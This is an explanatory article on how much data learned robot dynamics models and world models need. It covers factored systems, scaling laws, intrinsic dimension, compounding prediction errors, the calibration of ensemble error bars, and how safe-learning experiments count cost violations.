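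Such a factored model is easier to learn because it is much smaller. With 20 variables, 20 steps and two actions, its table has 12,800 entries. If each variable could depend on all 20, the table would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

The result depends on defining a "model-free" algorithm as one that has access only to the values a given set of functions assigns to the state, such as candidate estimates of future reward, and not to the state itself. In the hard problems, these values hide information about the state. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and avoid the lower bound. The model-based algorithm is also given more information at the start, because its list of candidate models must contain the true one and each candidate specifies the full dynamics. In standard treatments of factored systems, the agent is also given the list of which variables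 affect which.

Finding the best policy in a factored system is NP-hard even when the dynamics are known, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. An agent might therefore learn the dynamics from a modest amount of data but still be unable to compute the best policy.

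## What happens when large models are learned in practice?

Engineers now train neural networks to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest. The model represents each 240 × 320 image as 300 patches with 1,664 numbers per patch, about 500,000 numbers in total, and predicts the representation of the next image. For a Lipschitz function of 500,000 inputs, the worst-case sample count for an error of 0.1 is roughly a one followed by 500,000 zeros. The training data contain 6,692 hours of robot actions, or only about 10⁸ transitions at five steps a second. Yet a planner that used the largest version of the model grasped objects with a real robot arm in 67% of attempts.

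The images depend on far fewer than 500,000 variables. An arm with seven joints, a gripper and two loose objects has 20 position variables. But this explains only part of the success, because a Lipschitz function of 20 inputs would still need about 10²² samples, and 10⁸ are enough for only six inputs. They would be enough for 24 inputs if the function had a smoothness order of 4. The network probably also benefits from test recordings that resemble its training recordings, and from objects that affect one another only when they touch. It also benefited from earlier training. A separate network, the encoder, turns images into numbers, and engineers trained an earlier version of it on more than a million hours of internet video.

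### From ensembles to world models

In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, a method that trains a group of neural networks, called a deep ensemble, on the same transitions and plans with all of them. Where the networks disagree, the data probably don't determine the answer, so engineers use the spread of the predictions as an error bar.

World models extend this approach to camera images. PlaNet (2019) compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns a transition model for it. Dreamer (2020) trains a policy on trajectories that such a model predicts. DreamerV3 (2023) uses the same settings for many different tasks, and DayDreamer (2023) trains real robots to walk and handle objects.

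These methods have more trouble with complicated bodies. *DreamMimic* (2026) reports that Dreamer-style agents struggle with camera-based humanoid tasks in the HumanoidBench benchmark, and *TDMPBC* (2025) notes similar trouble for leading model-based methods on humanoids with dexterous hands. These results are scores for whole agents, so they don't show how model error depends on dimension. A low score could come from an inaccurate model, but also from poor exploration or the difficulty of searching over many joint commands.

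Zholus and colleagues combined 23 data sets from 12 robot platforms and trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The robot plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome looks most like a single image of the goal. With the largest model, the robot succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts, 50% of lifting attempts and 27% of attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Planning several steps ahead took a few seconds.

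Other groups have used far more data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a study with 500,000 hours of driving and another with over 270,000 hours of robot manipulation.

### How much data does it take to halve the error?

Many experiments find that a network's error falls as a power of the number of samples, N^(−a). Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. Stone's rate for noisy data gives a = β/(2β + d), so we can work out the number of inputs d that would produce a given exponent.

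| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Inputs d if β = 1 | Inputs d if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 times | 2 | 8 |
| 0.125 | 256 times | 6 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 8 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 10⁶ times | 18 | 72 |

We can't infer the dimension from the exponent alone, because a rough function of eight inputs and a smooth function of 32 inputs can have the same exponent. The exponent also depends on which error is measured. If the mean squared error falls as N^(−0.2), the typical error falls as N^(−0.1).

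Power laws are common even outside robotics. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), networks that estimate three magnetic parameters follow one as the training set grows from 224 to 114,688 samples. For world models, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, studied 8.6 years of recorded play from a video game and 14 days of robot-arm data. They describe the loss of a model with P parameters and N training inputs as

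loss = A/P^a + B/N^b + E

where A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

*Physical AI* lists a manipulation study in which the error also followed a power law in the amount of data, but small models stopped improving. The survey cautions that successive robot measurements are so similar that much of a data set acts like repeated data. An exponent measured against hours of recording therefore depends on how varied the recordings are.

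Zholus and colleagues measured how error falls with computing power instead of data. Each model predicts nine steps ahead on recordings from scenes it has never seen, and the score is the average difference between predicted and actual image features. The best score at each level of compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, follows

error = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where α and γ are fitted constants. They fitted this curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.001. On real-robot recordings, the formula gives an error of roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations and 0.22 at 10²³, with a floor of 0.218. No amount of extra compute would halve the error of 0.29, since half of it is below the floor.

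This floor fell when Zholus and colleagues changed the training method, so it isn't a fundamental limit. They expect that lowering it much further will take more varied data. They trained every model on several passes through the same collection of recordings, so we can't tell from their curve how much data it would take to halve the error.

Building known physics into a model can greatly reduce the data it needs. *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces and Random Features* (2024) compares two kernel models of a two-link robot arm. One has energy conservation and a symmetry built in, and the other is generic, with a Gaussian kernel. The generic model needed 1,023 training trajectories to match the physics-based model trained on 15 when both were evaluated on test data.

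Tight tolerances can require much more data than a power law would predict. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studies policies that imitate an expert at tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole. For a fixed success rate, the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the tolerance and c is a constant for the task. If a tolerance 2 mm above c takes ten times as much data as a very loose one, then 1 mm above c takes 100 times as much as the loose one, and 0.5 mm takes 10,000 times as much. These policies don't use a transition model, so the result only suggests that learning one accurate enough for a safety margin of a few millimetres could require a similarly large increase in data.

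### Does the exponent reveal the intrinsic dimension?

If the data lie near a k-dimensional surface, k should replace d in the exponent, as it does in the theorems on intrinsic dimension. To test this, we need to know k independently of the exponent. Particle physics is a rare field where we do, because the number of variables that describe a collision is known. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) compares this number with the measured exponents of networks that predict how likely each collision is. The theory gives a minimum exponent for each dimension, and the measured exponents were at least that large. They were often larger, probably because the theory assumes a simple fit around each data point, while a network can also learn how the function curves there.

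*The Geometric Wall* (2026) tests the idea on artificial surfaces of known dimension and curvature. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the network got wider, and curvature alone explained 9%. The experiment did not vary the amount of data, but it is good evidence that dimension can control a scaling exponent.

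Working backwards from an exponent to a dimension is much less reliable. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) does this for published language models with the formula k = 2/α, where α is the exponent for model size. The exponent from an influential 2020 study gives a dimension of 26.3, while the exponent from a 2022 study that trained its models on more suitable amounts of data gives about 5.7. The dimension of human language can't have changed that much between the two studies, so at least one of these exponents mainly reflects how the researchers trained their models.

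The results of Pearce and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Their models receive each image as a list of symbols, or tokens. We can calculate the ratio b/a of the two exponents in their formula from how the best model size grows with compute. With 256 tokens per image the ratio is about 1, and with 540 tokens it is between 1.7 and 3.5, depending on the fitting method. If the game's intrinsic dimension alone fixed both exponents, the ratio should be the same in both cases, because the physics of the game is the same.

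Power laws also have other explanations. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes one in which the frequencies of patterns in the data follow a power law. A network learns the common patterns first, so its error falls as a power law whatever the dimension of the data. This is plausible for robots, because most recorded motion is through free space and little of it involves unusual collisions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the power-law form may itself result from fitting too restrictive a curve.

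Direct measurements of k can also be misleading. In *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026), networks learn modular addition, a kind of clock arithmetic for which intrinsic dimension is undefined, yet standard estimators return a plausible number once the data are slightly perturbed. The fitted exponent also changes by about half between problem sizes, although the theory gives no reason for this.

A power law for a world model is consistent with the theory of intrinsic dimension but doesn't confirm it. A proper test would be to train the same kind of network on robots with different, known numbers of moving parts and check whether the data exponent changes as predicted. There seems to be no published test of this kind for large world models.

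### Changing the number of variables

The closest experiment with learned dynamics is in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022). Lambert, Pister and Calandra trained networks on simulated linear systems with 3, 9, 27 and 81 state variables. When they simply added variables, the prediction error rose rapidly, because each variable then depended on a larger sum of others. When they limited the size of these sums, the error at the start of a prediction rose, but it didn't grow faster along the trajectory. They concluded that dimension matters much less than the system's dynamics.

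Three facts weaken this conclusion. Linear systems with noise in every direction need only polynomially many samples, so no theory predicts exponential growth here. The training set stayed at 100 trajectories, so the experiment didn't measure how much more data a larger system needs to reach the same accuracy. Most importantly, the effect of the actions changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so the network couldn't learn it. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold, and in the three-variable system a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the network. Most of the error in the main tests therefore probably didn't reflect how well the network had learned the dynamics.

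The experiments show that the number of recorded variables can be misleading. For a simulated arm, Lambert and colleagues replaced each joint angle with its sine and cosine, which raised the number of state variables from 10 to 15. Predictions improved because sines and cosines don't jump when a joint completes a full turn.

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of dimension in a related problem. They simulated robot arms with two, three and four links under a fixed controller, started each arm from many random states, and used the final states to estimate the set of all states the arm could reach. They measured worst-case error, as uniform error does, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set.

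| State variables | Data to halve the error, random starts | Data to halve the error, targeted starts | Worst-case theory, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times | 16 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times | 64 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times | 256 times |

We calculate these factors from the slopes that Liu and colleagues report. With random starts, the arm with eight state variables behaves like a worst-case system with six. Choosing the starting states to find the edges of the set helps considerably, but the number of samples needed still rises with each added link.

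The simulator supplies the exact dynamics in this experiment, so no model is learned. The experiment shows that even an agent with a perfect model would need rapidly growing numbers of simulated runs to find every reachable state this way. These runs take computing time instead of real flights. No one seems to have published the matching measurement for learned models, the number of transitions needed to reach a fixed uniform error as a nonlinear robot gains joints.

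### Errors over long predictions

In Lambert and colleagues' linear systems, prediction error depended mainly on stability. The error levelled off after a few steps when the dynamics shrank earlier deviations, but grew too fast to plot when the dynamics amplified them, as the error-growth formula predicts for L above 1. On simulated robots, the error also often levelled off, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control.

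Building stability into the network can help. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) tests this on damped pendulums with up to eight links (16 state variables). Over 999 predicted steps, an ordinary network's error kept growing. Another network also learned a Lyapunov function, which forces its predictions to settle down. Its error fell towards the end because the real pendulum was also coming to rest. This approach suits systems that lose energy, but not a drone that has to balance with its motors.

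Zholus and colleagues changed the training instead. They first trained their models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to reach a point behind a large appliance, and bigger models weren't reliably better at this. The 300-million-parameter model beat the one with a billion. When they trained the models on ten-step predictions in the last phase, performance rose steadily with compute, although with models under 300 million parameters the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

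Different abilities appeared at very different levels of compute:

- moving the arm to a target: about 10²⁰ operations
- moving it while holding an object: about 3 × 10²⁰
- going around an obstacle: between 10²¹ and 10²²
- pushing an object towards a target: about 10²²

Pushing was learned last, after a hundred times as much compute as moving the arm. This fits the theory, because contact makes the dynamics less smooth. It could also have a simpler cause, which is that the object takes up so little of the image that a model can ignore it and still have a low average error.

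### What low average error leaves out

The pushing task shows how average error can hide a serious mistake. The prediction error on new scenes fell smoothly as compute grew, but no model could push the object towards its target until compute reached about 10²² operations. If an object covers three of an image's 300 patches, an extra error of 1.0 on each of them raises the average by only 0.01, about as much as the last tenfold increase in compute lowered it.

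To check safety, an engineer would need to know the largest possible error, in centimetres, in the predicted position of a hand or an obstacle across all the states the robot might reach. Zholus and colleagues' score is an average over image features, which have no fixed conversion to centimetres. The success rates don't measure safety either, because a failed attempt to place an object isn't necessarily unsafe.

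Pearce and colleagues found that a world model's training loss correlates at around 0.8 with the quality of its generated video. A low loss is therefore a reasonable guide to which model is better overall, but it doesn't limit how large the model's worst error can be.

### Can the error bars be trusted?

An agent can stay safe with an inaccurate model if it can identify where the model is inaccurate. RoboJEPA gives a single prediction with no error bar. An ensemble provides an error bar, but its networks have similar designs and are trained on the same data, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose a drone's flight data contain no fast descents, and five networks predict that a fast descent causes a loss of lift between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s². If the true loss is 3 m/s², the small spread understates the error. A Gaussian-process model with a suitable kernel would have a wider error bar for fast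 descents.

Engineers can test error bars by counting how often the true outcome lies inside them. As with conformal bands, the overall rate can be good even if the bars usually miss the true outcome in some group of cases. A useful test therefore needs separate results for cases such as fast descents, which requires flying them to collect data.

Vignola and colleagues warn that a neural-network model trained from scratch is typically poorly calibrated at first, so they start the ensemble version of their safe-learning algorithm from recorded data. Their experiments with this version report rewards and costs, which show whether the whole system behaved well but not how often the next state was inside the ensemble's spread. Lambert and colleagues compared the accuracy of ensembles and simpler models and found that the ranking changed from one robot to another. No one appears to have published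 how often a large robot world model's error bars contain the true value in situations unlike its training data.

### Counting violations during training

Vignola and colleagues tracked costs in every training episode, whereas many benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning score only the final policy. Their ensemble version stayed within the cost limit throughout online learning, on tasks from two standard benchmarks, Safety Gym and RWRL. On one task, which involves a pole on a cart, they also varied the number of networks in the ensemble. Five were enough to stay within the limit, and adding more widened the margin but slightly reduced reward.

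These tests count episodes that went over a cost budget, not accidents, so an episode with several small collisions could still count as safe.

Small changes to a method can also matter. Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing possible dynamics from a Gaussian process, with five runs of each on two tasks. Two caused no violations. The third drew new functions from the updated model before every episode, and its reported average and spread on the cart task imply that one of the five runs exceeded its budget of 1.5 by about 0.13.

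The 25 clean runs on each benchmark task are not fully independent, because Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models on the same recorded data and continued from each one five times. If the danger comes mainly from chance events during online learning, 25 clean runs show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 11% of runs would break the limit. If it comes mainly from a bad starting model, there are only five independent tests, and at the same confidence level up to 45% of starting models could still be unsafe.
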